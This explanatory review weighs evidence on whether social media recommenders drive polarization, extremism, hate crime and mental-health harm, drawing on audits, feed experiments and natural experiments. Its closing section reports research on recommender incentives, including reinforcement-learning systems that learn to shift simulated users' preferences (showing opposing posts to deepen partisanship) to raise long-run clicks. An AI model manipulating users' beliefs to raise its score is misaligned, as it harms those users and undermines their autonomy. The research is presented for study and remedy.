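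The experiment therefore shows that, on average, YouTube in 2023 did not push people who clicked blindly towards extremes, but it leaves open how much a selective viewer would have watched without recommendations.

### Newer audits of TikTok, X and YouTube

Recent audits often use language models to decide how an automated account behaves. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 such accounts in September 2025 and January 2026 for *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used each video's description and audio transcript to classify whether it matched the account's assigned interests. If it did, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it.

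In one part of the audit, the researchers trained 32 accounts on a single divisive topic, eight accounts per topic, and then let them watch cooking videos as well. Over 15 days, TikTok showed the eight accounts in each group this many videos on their topic:

| Topic | Videos shown |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Cooking took over the feeds of the last three groups, while politics stayed at roughly 60% to 80% of the feed for most of the period. Popularity alone doesn't explain the difference, since hashtags about vaccines and US politics were both very popular. So whether TikTok drew people deeper into what they watched varied between groups, even within one month.

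Four more accounts watched left-wing and right-wing political videos equally, but their feeds leaned strongly towards videos critical of the right. Audits of TikTok around the 2024 US election, by contrast, had found a lean towards the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US during their fieldwork may partly explain their result.

On X, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, compared the "For You" feed with the chronological "Following" feed. Their paper is recent but their fieldwork is from November 2024, before the changes to X's weights described earlier. They ran 1,120 accounts with 14 personas drawn from US census and political survey data, and GPT-4o chose what each account liked and whom it followed. For each kind of post they calculated:

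amplification = (share of posts in "For You" ÷ share in "Following" − 1) × 100%

For example, if toxic posts made up 6% of the "For You" feed and 4% of the other, amplification would be 50%. The "For You" feed amplified toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning personas.

For the reasons given earlier, comparing these two feeds can't isolate the effect of the ranking. In this audit, the accounts had even picked whom to follow from X's suggestions.

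*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit covering the 2022 US midterm elections, reports that the ranking affected users' exposure to partisan and low-quality material. These effects were small compared with the differences between users who followed left-leaning networks and those who followed right-leaning ones.

YouTube has become harder to study because, as *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes, it no longer gives outside software the data that many earlier audits relied on. Researchers can still run browsers and record what YouTube shows. For *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a team did this from machines in Kyrgyzstan, with YouTube set to Kyrgyz, and recorded the home page, search results, autoplay and sidebar separately. Recording them separately is valuable because the sidebar and home page behaved differently in the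 counterfactual-bot experiments.

### Why the results differ

Some disagreements come from how the audits were done. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier work. One of the original audits had found that following an account influenced TikTok's recommendations most. In January and February 2025, how long the simulated user watched videos had the most influence. Changing the measure of personalisation, or slightly changing the simulated user's interests, could also reverse a finding.

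Mosnar and colleagues then requested their accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law. The records suggested that the recommender may not have used the accounts' likes and follows in some tests. On the website, following did not seem to work even for ordinary users. An auditor who didn't check for this might conclude that following has no effect, when the recommender never received the follows. Most TikTok audits have used the website, although *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) introduces a method for testing the phone app.

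The results also depend on the simulated user's viewing history. An account with no history misses personalisation altogether, while one that watches only far-right videos exaggerates its effect. Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that some earlier bots watched a higher concentration of extreme content than any real person does.

The choice between the mean and the median can reverse a finding. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) describes an analysis of videos about Israel and Gaza in which the mean number of views was nearly five times higher for pro-Palestinian videos, but the median was slightly lower. A few very popular videos had raised the mean. The paper also advises outside auditors who lack a company's cooperation to report only correlations and to state their limits.

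Averages over users can hide large effects on a small group in the same way. Suppose a recommender cuts extremist video viewing by six minutes a week for 990 of its 1,000 users and raises it by five hours a week for the other ten. Average viewing falls by about three minutes a week, so it would be true to say that the recommender moderates viewing on average, even though ten people watch far more extremist video because of it. In the X audit, changing an account's displayed age, gender or location had almost no effect on average, but significant effects within particular personas were about twice as common as chance would produce.

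### Users' demand or the platform's supply

There is a strong case that demand drove viewing on YouTube after 2019. Most people who watched extremist channels already subscribed to one, and nearly half of the views followed a visit to another site. Their attitudes in 2018 predicted their viewing in 2020. Bots that switched from copying users to only following recommendations ended up with more moderate videos, especially if they had copied the heaviest far-right viewers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues sought out these extreme users, which partly answers the complaint that studies overlook them. They add that when the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users found similar conspiratorial material elsewhere, as one would expect if demand drove viewing.

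The opposing case is that audits miss the few people who later commit violence. They are so rare that a finding about seven heavy viewers, or even 93 far-right histories, may not apply to them. Heavy consumers of extremist video are also unlikely to let academics record their browsing. People whom YouTube drew in before 2019 would appear in later studies as loyal subscribers who were already seeking out the channels. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* points out that evidence about subscriptions does not rule out that recommendations first introduced people to the channels. The platform also keeps recommending extremist channels to people who are already watching them. In Chen and colleagues' data, 41.1% of the recommendations beside an extremist channel's video led to another extremist channel's video, and non-subscribers made about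 half of the clicks on recommendations to such channels.

Few people's views become more extreme, so one approach is to start with those whose views did. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) does this, using participants' viewing records. Studying real viewing avoids the artificiality of bots, but selecting people by outcome can't by itself show what caused the change.

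On this evidence, YouTube probably did not commonly turn ordinary viewers towards extremists after 2019. There is much less support for the claim that it never introduced a receptive person to extremist channels, and none of these audits could establish that. The YouTube findings may not hold for TikTok, where the "For You" page selects the videos and leaves less room for subscriptions and outside links.

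For an individual, the dispute is often about how he found each channel. Suppose 90 of the man's 100 videos came from five channels he subscribed to, and the other ten came from recommendations. By a count of views, the recommender accounts for a tenth of his viewing. But if the company's logs show that he first saw four of the five channels on his home page, the recommender could have contributed far more, depending on whether he would have found them anyway.

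## Measuring what exposure does to beliefs and conduct

Even a complete record of what the man watched can't show how the videos affected him. He may have hated immigrants already, and if so he would have sought out the same videos and might have attacked the shopkeeper without them. Comparing people who watch such videos with people who don't has the same problem, because the two groups differed before the viewing began.

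If users are randomly assigned to feeds, the groups are alike on average in everything else, including old grudges, so a later difference that is too big to be luck must come from the feed. Researchers often report the difference in standard deviations (SD). On a bell curve, a person in the middle who moves up by 0.1 SD overtakes about 4% of the population.

Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party rather than disagreement about policy. Participants typically rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

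### Little change on Facebook, Instagram and a copy of YouTube

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, conducted with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election. For three months, some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram got a chronological feed while others kept the ranked one, with more than 20,000 users on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy material on both, and less uncivil material on Facebook. But their affective polarization, positions on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

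This result reflects how the two platforms ranked posts in 2020, and both have since changed their ranking. The comparison group also did not have an ordinary Facebook feed throughout the study. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced misinformation.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, by Naijia Liu and colleagues, describes four experiments on a website built to look like YouTube. The researchers recruited 8,883 Americans between 2021 and 2024. In the first three experiments, each person watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from real YouTube recommendations. The site always offered some people three videos that took the same side as the one they had just watched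 and one that took the other side. It offered the rest two from each side. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

The slanted mix changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Compared with the balanced mix, the liberal share of the videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04. Only two groups, both in the third experiment, shifted significantly, by 0.03 and 0.05.

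The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" directly. People watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed about equally extreme or became steadily more extreme, and the escalation had no detectable effect on their opinions. The side the series took did shift the opinions of moderates, so the survey could detect an effect.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that one evening of slanted recommendations converts ordinary viewers, but much weaker evidence against a claim about months of viewing. Each person made only four choices, so even the 12-point change amounts to about half a video per person. For ethical reasons, the researchers also avoided subjects such as white nationalism, the kind of material that matters most in a case like the man's. They acknowledge that they can't rule out effects on a small, susceptible group.

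### Changes in feelings and opinions on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of post in the feed. They asked 1,256 X users to install a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that had at least four.

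After three days of ordinary use, the extension altered feeds for seven days. It pushed flagged posts far down some users' feeds and inserted extra flagged posts into others'. Each group had its own control group.

People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and from 0.17 to 4.79, so the true effects could be almost nothing or nearly twice these estimates. Flagged posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, by roughly 4 to 5 points out of 100, but the researchers found no such difference in the survey after the experiment.

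The researchers' own software reordered the posts, so this experiment shows how exposure to hostile posts affects people, but not how many such posts X's engagement objective adds.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares tweets selected by Twitter's ranking with the newest tweets from accounts that users followed. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from each list for 806 users, who answered questions about every tweet without being told which list it came from. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD).

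For each tweet, users also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 SD, but they liked the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD less than the chronological ones. So the usual defence that the ranking gives people what they want did not hold for political tweets.

The researchers then built a third list from the tweets that each user said they wanted. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than the engagement ranking, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. Compared with the engagement ranking, the list did not significantly change how users felt about either side. Asking users what they want to see is therefore not an obvious remedy for polarization.

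Milli and colleagues measured feelings right after each tweet, and such feelings may fade within the hour. It would also be wrong to combine their result with that of Piccardi and colleagues to calculate how much X's ranking polarizes its users, because the two teams worked in different years and defined hostile posts differently.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test of X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the "For You" or the "Following" feed for seven weeks. About three quarters had been using "For You" and the rest "Following", so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on separately from the effect of switching it off.

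Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations overall. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 7.4 percentage points more common among those who switched. Switching the ranking off changed none of these views, and neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

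The accounts that people followed help explain the difference. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservative activists, and some people who had newly switched to it began following those activists. After the seven weeks, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. People who gave up the ranked feed kept following the same accounts, so it still partly influenced what they saw.

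Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment differed from those who kept the default. They were somewhat older and better educated, for instance. The result held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain some of it.

The longest of these experiments lasted six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 US adults saw on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Each person kept the platforms' own ranking or got one of five alternatives. One alternative favoured compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable outlets.

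Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being or on support for partisan violence. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day. The increase on X weakens the assumption that a less divisive ranking must reduce the time people spend on a platform.

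### How both sets of results can be right

| Experiment | People | Length | Change to what people saw | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 on each platform | 3 months | Chronological feed instead of ranked | No significant effect |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 | About 23 minutes | One-sided or escalating videos | 0.03 and 0.05 on a 0–1 scale in two groups, otherwise none |
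| Milli and colleagues | 806 | One sitting | Ranked tweets against chronological | 0.17 SD worse feelings about the other side, right after reading |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | Fewer or more hostile political posts | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Ranked feed on or off | 0.12 SD more conservative when switched on, nothing when switched off |
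| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | 6 months | Five alternative rankings | 0.027 SD less polarization |

People on both sides of the public argument quote one or two rows of this table. The rows are compatible because the experiments tested different questions.

The experiments differed in how much they changed people's feeds and how narrowly they targeted the change. Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine tenths of one kind of hostile post. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. In 2020, the chronological feed showed Facebook users more untrustworthy political material, which might make them more hostile, and less uncivil material, which might make them less hostile. A null result from such a switch doesn't show that each of the changes is harmless.

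Longer exposure did not consistently produce larger effects. Milli and colleagues recorded clear reactions within one sitting, but 23 minutes of slanted videos left most people's opinions unchanged. The six-month experiment found a very small change, and the three-month one found no significant change. Effects can build up over time, but people can also get used to a feed or look elsewhere for what it no longer shows them.

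The 2020 experiment also took the ranking away from people who had used it for years. If the findings on X carry over, this is the wrong way to test whether the ranking had influenced them, because its effects can persist after it is removed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the null result on Meta's platforms. The explanation fits the result, but nobody has run the opposite experiment, turning the ranking on for people without it, on Facebook, where almost everyone already has the ranked feed.

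Experiments that give individual users different feeds also miss how those users affect each other. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* reports a 2026 field experiment on Facebook in which one campaign reached about a million users. The researchers varied whether users saw supportive comments below a post, opposing ones, both or none. A handful of commenters changed how a much larger audience engaged with the post. If a ranked feed makes one person in a hundred write angrier comments, people in the control group will read them too, and the difference between the groups will understate the feed's effect.

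*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) applies this point to the seven-week experiment on X. In its model, a chronological feed consistently makes the whole debate less segregated, even though the experiment found no significant change in individual users' polarization. The model's result depends on assumptions about how people share posts, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement. Still, the model shows that changing a feed can affect the network even when an experiment finds no significant effect on individual users.

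Stray and colleagues expect that using their rankings for everyone would reduce polarization further, partly because politicians and journalists would have less reason to produce outrage. This prediction is plausible but unconfirmed.

Some null results also come from experiments that were too small. Suppose two groups have n people each and the researchers survey everyone once. The smallest difference that they have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, is roughly:

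2.8 × √(2/n) SD

Detecting a difference of 0.027 SD with a single survey would require about 21,500 people in each group. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they also had each person's earlier answers, which removes much of the noise. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes an experiment in which some of 700 users turn off personalization for two weeks. With 350 people in each group and a single survey, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.21 SD or more. If it found no effect on mental health or polarization, an effect several times larger than the one in the six-month experiment could still exist.

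### From attitudes to acts

None of these experiments measured violence, so a court or regulator that relies on them has to assume something about how opinions turn into acts. Its conclusion can depend more on that assumption than on the experimental results.

Suppose hostility follows a bell curve and only people more than four standard deviations above the average, about one in 30,000, are dangerous. If a better ranking lowered everyone's hostility by 0.027 standard deviations, the number of people above that line would fall by about 11%. An effect too small to notice in daily life could then prevent many assaults. But if the ranking only softened the views of mild partisans and left the most hostile people as they were, the average could fall by the same amount without changing the number of assaults.

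The experiments include too few people at the extreme to distinguish between these possibilities. Stray and colleagues asked directly about support for partisan violence and found no significant effect. Affective polarization may also be a poor proxy for danger, since researchers disagree about whether it leads to political violence. People can hate the other party without ever becoming violent, and measuring that hatred could miss attackers who don't support any party.

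Conduct on the platform is easier to measure, and experiments often find that feeds change it. In the YouTube experiments, slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and sometimes how long they stayed. On X, people followed new accounts. Following an activist can shape what someone sees for years, but choosing videos and following accounts are very different from committing an assault.

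### Access to a platform and hate crime

To study violence itself, economists have mostly used natural experiments instead of random assignment. They look for events that made some places use a platform more than others for reasons unrelated to hatred. The value of such a study depends on whether the event really was unrelated to hatred.

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and 2017. They used posts on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany to measure anti-refugee feeling online. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in towns with heavy Facebook use than in similar towns with light use.

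That pattern alone proves little, because a crime by a refugee might produce both angry posts and revenge attacks, and towns with more Facebook users might react more strongly for other reasons. The researchers therefore looked at internet and Facebook outages, whose causes, such as cable faults, don't depend on how people feel about refugees. If Facebook only reflected local anger, the link between posts and attacks should persist during an outage. The link weakened or disappeared, as one would expect if the platform helped to spread the anger.

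In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023), the same two researchers used a chance difference in how Twitter spread across counties. The service first became popular in March 2007 at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. Visitors who joined there kept using it at home, and their home counties still had more Twitter users years later. Those counties might have been unusual anyway, so the researchers also accounted for the home counties of people who were interested in the festival but had joined Twitter before it. After Donald Trump began his presidential campaign in 2015, anti-Muslim hate crimes rose more in the counties with more Twitter use.

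This design assumes that the 2007 festival affected later hate crimes only through Twitter. It also relies on police reports of hate crime, which US police forces submit voluntarily and unevenly. If Twitter use made victims or local officers more likely to report an incident, some of the rise in recorded hate crime would come from increased reporting.

*Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, found that greater use of the Russian social network VK led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where support for nationalists had been high before VK existed. VK's first users were largely fellow students of its founder, Pavel Durov, at Saint Petersburg State University, and they invited friends from their home cities. Cities that had sent students there in Durov's years therefore got VK earlier than cities that had sent them a few years before or after.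 The researchers used this difference in timing to estimate VK's effect.

The effect was stronger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped people who already shared a hatred to find each other. The researchers also found signs that VK changed the opinions of some young and less educated people. If a recommender contributes to harm by connecting people, its group and friend suggestions deserve as much attention as its ranking of posts. An investigator who looked only for a change in the man's beliefs would miss harm caused this way.

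The three studies support the claim that social media can increase hate crime, at least where hostility already exists. They are evidence of general causation by a platform, but seldom by its recommender. An outage removes private messages, groups, event pages and news along with the ranking, and early adoption brings them all to a town together, so neither isolates the effect of ranking. Twitter showed tweets in chronological order until 2016, so ranking can't explain anything its users did before then.

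The recommender's share of such an effect could be anywhere from none to all. It could even be negative, if the ranking buries more hateful posts than a chronological feed would. A lawyer who cites the German study to show that Facebook's engagement objective caused an attack has not established that share. The studies also don't show which attacks would not have happened without the exposure, because an average effect doesn't show how any one person was affected.

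### Access to a platform and mental health

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied direct harm in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread from college to college. The researchers compared students' answers to a long-running health survey before and after Facebook reached their college, and used colleges that didn't have it yet to estimate how the answers would have changed anyway.

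The method is called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, average distress at one college rises from 50 to 54 points over the period in which Facebook arrives. At a second college, still without Facebook, it rises from 48 to 50:

effect = (54 − 50) − (50 − 48) = 2 points

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected both colleges equally, such as a recession. The calculation assumes that without Facebook, distress would have risen by the same amount at both. Facebook began with elite colleges, so researchers need to check this assumption, usually by looking at whether distress changed by similar amounts at the colleges in earlier years.

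Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, and the evidence suggests that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with each other. This is among the best evidence that a social media platform can harm mental health. It shows that a social network can do harm without a recommender, because Facebook had no News Feed until September 2006. While the site was spreading through the colleges, students looked up each other's profiles, and no ranked feed chose posts for them. People often cite the study against today's feeds. A modern recommender might make such comparisons worse by selecting the most enviable photographs, but showing that would require separate evidence.

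*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports a later randomized experiment that also tested access. People gave up either Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, while the control group gave up the same platform for only the first week. Leaving Facebook for the full six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 standard deviations.

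Experiments on ranking have found less. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues detected an effect on well-being. These results don't settle the claims about teenagers and eating disorders. The six-month experiment included only adults, ran only on desktop computers and altered mostly political posts, so it didn't test how hundreds of dieting videos on a phone affect a 14-year-old girl.

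### Myanmar

People who say that a recommender contributed to mass violence most often cite Myanmar. Starting in August 2017, the army killed and raped Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and burned their villages, driving more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. The following year, a UN fact-finding mission called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people seeking to spread hatred, in a country where most users regarded Facebook as the internet. Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief and removed pages the military had run under false identities. It also accepted it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

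In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International went further and blamed the ranking itself. Drawing on leaked company documents, it argued that Facebook had actively spread anti-Rohingya posts in pursuit of engagement, and that the company had ample warning.

These documents establish what the system was built to promote, that hateful posts were widespread, that the army ran an organised campaign, and that outsiders had warned the company. They also bear on what Facebook should have foreseen. But they can't show how much less violence there would have been under another ranking, or with no Facebook at all.

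This quantity is probably hard to guess. Myanmar's army had driven out some 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and a similar number in the early 1990s, long before Facebook existed. In 2017 many of the killers were soldiers under orders, and their feeds may have had little to do with what they did. The ranking could still have mattered in other ways, for example by leading civilians to join in or by persuading the public to accept the army's actions. Showing each of these effects would take different evidence, and no published study has matched what people in Rakhine State saw on Facebook with what they did.

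The 2014 riots in Mandalay come close to a natural experiment. They broke out after a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook, and two people died. The authorities blocked Facebook and the violence subsided, but they also imposed a curfew, so nobody can tell which measure worked. The German study used many outages, most of which had nothing to do with policing, whereas Mandalay had only one block, imposed because of the riots.

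We can reasonably conclude that Facebook contributed to the spread of hatred against the Rohingya, and the company has accepted some responsibility. The evidence that its recommender in particular contributed to the killings is weaker than many accounts imply. Researchers could improve that evidence by using Meta's logs to work out how far the army's posts would have spread in a chronological feed, but they would still have to rely on testimony to link reading the posts to the killings.

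### What a study of the whole chain would need

No study has yet followed the whole chain from the objective to the injury with a credible comparison at each step. One that did would need to:

1. Vary the recommender itself, for example by lowering the weight on replies, and keep access to the platform the same for everyone.
2. Log what each person saw and opened, so that the researchers know the real dose.
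3. Include new users as well as long-standing ones, because the experience on X suggests that switching a ranking on and switching it off are different tests.
4. Measure beliefs, sleep, mood and new contacts several times over a year or more.
5. Link the accounts, with strict privacy protection, to police and hospital records.
6. Assign whole towns to one ranking or the other, so that most of a user's friends and likely victims live in the same group.

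The sixth point addresses injuries like the shopkeeper's, which a test that assigns users individually can miss. If researchers assign whole towns instead, they can count every assault in a town, whoever committed it.

Sample size is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose one user in 10,000 commits a serious assault in a year, and a ranking raises that rate by a fifth, to 1.2 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 4.3 million people in each group, even with perfect records. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals would raise the number further, because people in the same town resemble each other and so provide less independent information.

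Platforms can run experiments on millions of users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes one with 8 million users of an Indian video app, 2 million of whom received randomly chosen posts instead of a personalized feed. The experiment measured conduct on the app, specifically how users interacted with toxic posts about minorities. Extending such an experiment to assaults would require police data, consent rules that a regulator could defend, and a company willing to find out whether its recommendations contribute to violence.

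Researchers could run the experiment without exposing anyone to extra danger by giving the supposedly safer ranking to half the towns and leaving the other half with their current feed.

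## Testing whether the system gains by changing its users

A recommender can change people in two ways that look the same from outside. The change may be a side effect, meaning the system would have scored just as high without it. Or the change may raise the score, so that training favours whatever causes it. Researchers call the second case an incentive, which means that a certain way of behaving scores better on the objective, without implying that the system wants anything.

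Such an incentive can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a recommender can show the man who assaulted a shopkeeper either football videos or videos about the imaginary plot. He clicks on 40% of football videos however many he sees. He clicks on 30% of the first ten plot videos, but those ten draw him in, and he clicks on 50% of the rest.

| Number of videos over which the system adds up clicks | Clicks if it shows only football | Clicks if it shows only the plot |
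|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 30 | 12 | 3 + 10 = 13 |

Recommending football gets more clicks over ten videos, but changing what the man likes gets more over 30. The engineers could have created this incentive just by lengthening the period over which the system counts clicks, perhaps because they thought long-run satisfaction mattered more than the next click. The usual method for such long-run objectives is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps.

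### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows where such an incentive could exist. It has arrows from causes to effects and marks the system's decision and its score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. In words, the arrows are:

- original opinions → the system's model of those opinions → posts
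- original opinions → later opinions
- posts → later opinions
- posts → clicks
- later opinions → clicks

An "instrumental control incentive" on a variable is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the score. Later opinions meet this criterion through the path posts → later opinions → clicks, but original opinions don't, because no arrow leads to them from the posts.

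The same check works for other harms. If posts keep a teenager awake and her tiredness doesn't affect her clicks, her lost sleep is a side effect. If tired people scroll for longer, there is an arrow from tiredness to the score, and the system could gain by keeping her up.

The formal definition compares two expected scores. Keep the posts that the best possible system would show, but give the user the opinions that some other posts, d, would have produced:

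expected clicks with the opinions produced by d ≠ expected clicks with the user's actual opinions

If the two differ for every best system, the effect on opinions matters to the score. The diagram alone can't establish this because it contains no numbers. It shows that an incentive is possible but, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, not how strong one incentive is compared with another. Almost any recommender that counts clicks over time will have the path through later opinions, so finding that path is weak evidence against a particular company.

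The diagram is more useful for redesign. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separate model of how the original user would respond to each post offered on its own. This removes the arrow from later opinions to the score, so the system no longer gains from changes in opinion, though they may still happen. But people also develop interests for their own reasons, and a system that relied on an old model would continue to leave those new interests out of account.

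### Whether training finds the incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a system learns to exploit such an opportunity. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it later receives. A news recommender can cause it by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict, or by changing the interests of those who stay. The shift can also be beneficial, as when a collision alarm reduces crashes.

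They call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would raise the score, "revealed" if the training method would find it given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the trained system behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden".

One of their tests is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises its score in the next round by a full point. A learner that counts only the present round should never cooperate, and with ordinary training such learners almost always learned not to. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the learners often began to cooperate. Each still counted only the present round, but those that happened to cooperate scored better over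 time and were more likely to be copied.

In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests change faster and further. The researchers had built the simulation so that interests could change, so the result is not evidence of how easily real people change. Their remedy, which moved learners between separate copies of the environment, worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

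The result matters for real platforms because a company can create an outer loop by hand. If it tests many versions of a short-sighted ranking and keeps whichever brings the most people back after a month, it selects for long-run effects that no single version was trained to produce. How often this happens in practice is an open question.

### User tampering and preference shifts

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for a recommender manipulating users' opinions to raise long-run engagement. Tampering is "learnable" if the system could gain reward by influencing users' preferences. The system "exploits" tampering if any of its recommendations differs from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't change users' preferences.

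The test used five simulated users and a program that made 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The simulation was designed so that posts from the opposing side strengthened partisan users' preference for their own side. With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half it returned to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to polarize the centrist, so it recommended what that user already liked.

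A much simpler program earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the best results. So the gain from tampering was small even in an environment built to allow it, yet training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy. If the gain were also small on a real platform, a company would find it hard to argue that a safer design was too expensive.

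The definition of tampering is also broader than the name suggests. A recommender that varies its cookery videos so that people don't tire of them would count as tampering, because it is responding to its own effect on their preferences. Anyone using the definition to identify harm therefore still has to decide which changes in users' preferences are bad.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do that before a system goes live. A company would first train a model of how users' preferences change, using records of what they saw and chose. It would then simulate the new recommender and score the chosen items by the users' new preferences, by the preferences they began with, and by those they would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives results for simulated users:

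| Simulated recommender | Score by users' new preferences | Score by their original preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for unwanted shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system looks best when judged only by users' new preferences, and worst by the other two measures. Its users were content with things they would not have chosen before. The short-sighted system also changed preferences, though less, so removing the long-run objective doesn't eliminate the side effects.

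Carroll and colleagues chose the simulation so that a long-run system would manipulate its users, and they say that not every real setting will have this property. They use a random recommender to stand in for having no recommender, and this choice is open to the objections raised earlier about comparisons. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lets the baseline depend on a person's culture and stage of development, and proposes limits on the speed and total amount of change relative to it. This is more realistic, but it leaves more room to argue about what the baseline should be.

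### What platforms optimise

Many deployed recommenders mainly predict immediate responses. X's published formula, for example, adds up one viewer's predicted reactions to one post. Such a system has a weaker incentive to change people, because changing a viewer so that they react more next month does not raise the score of a post shown today.

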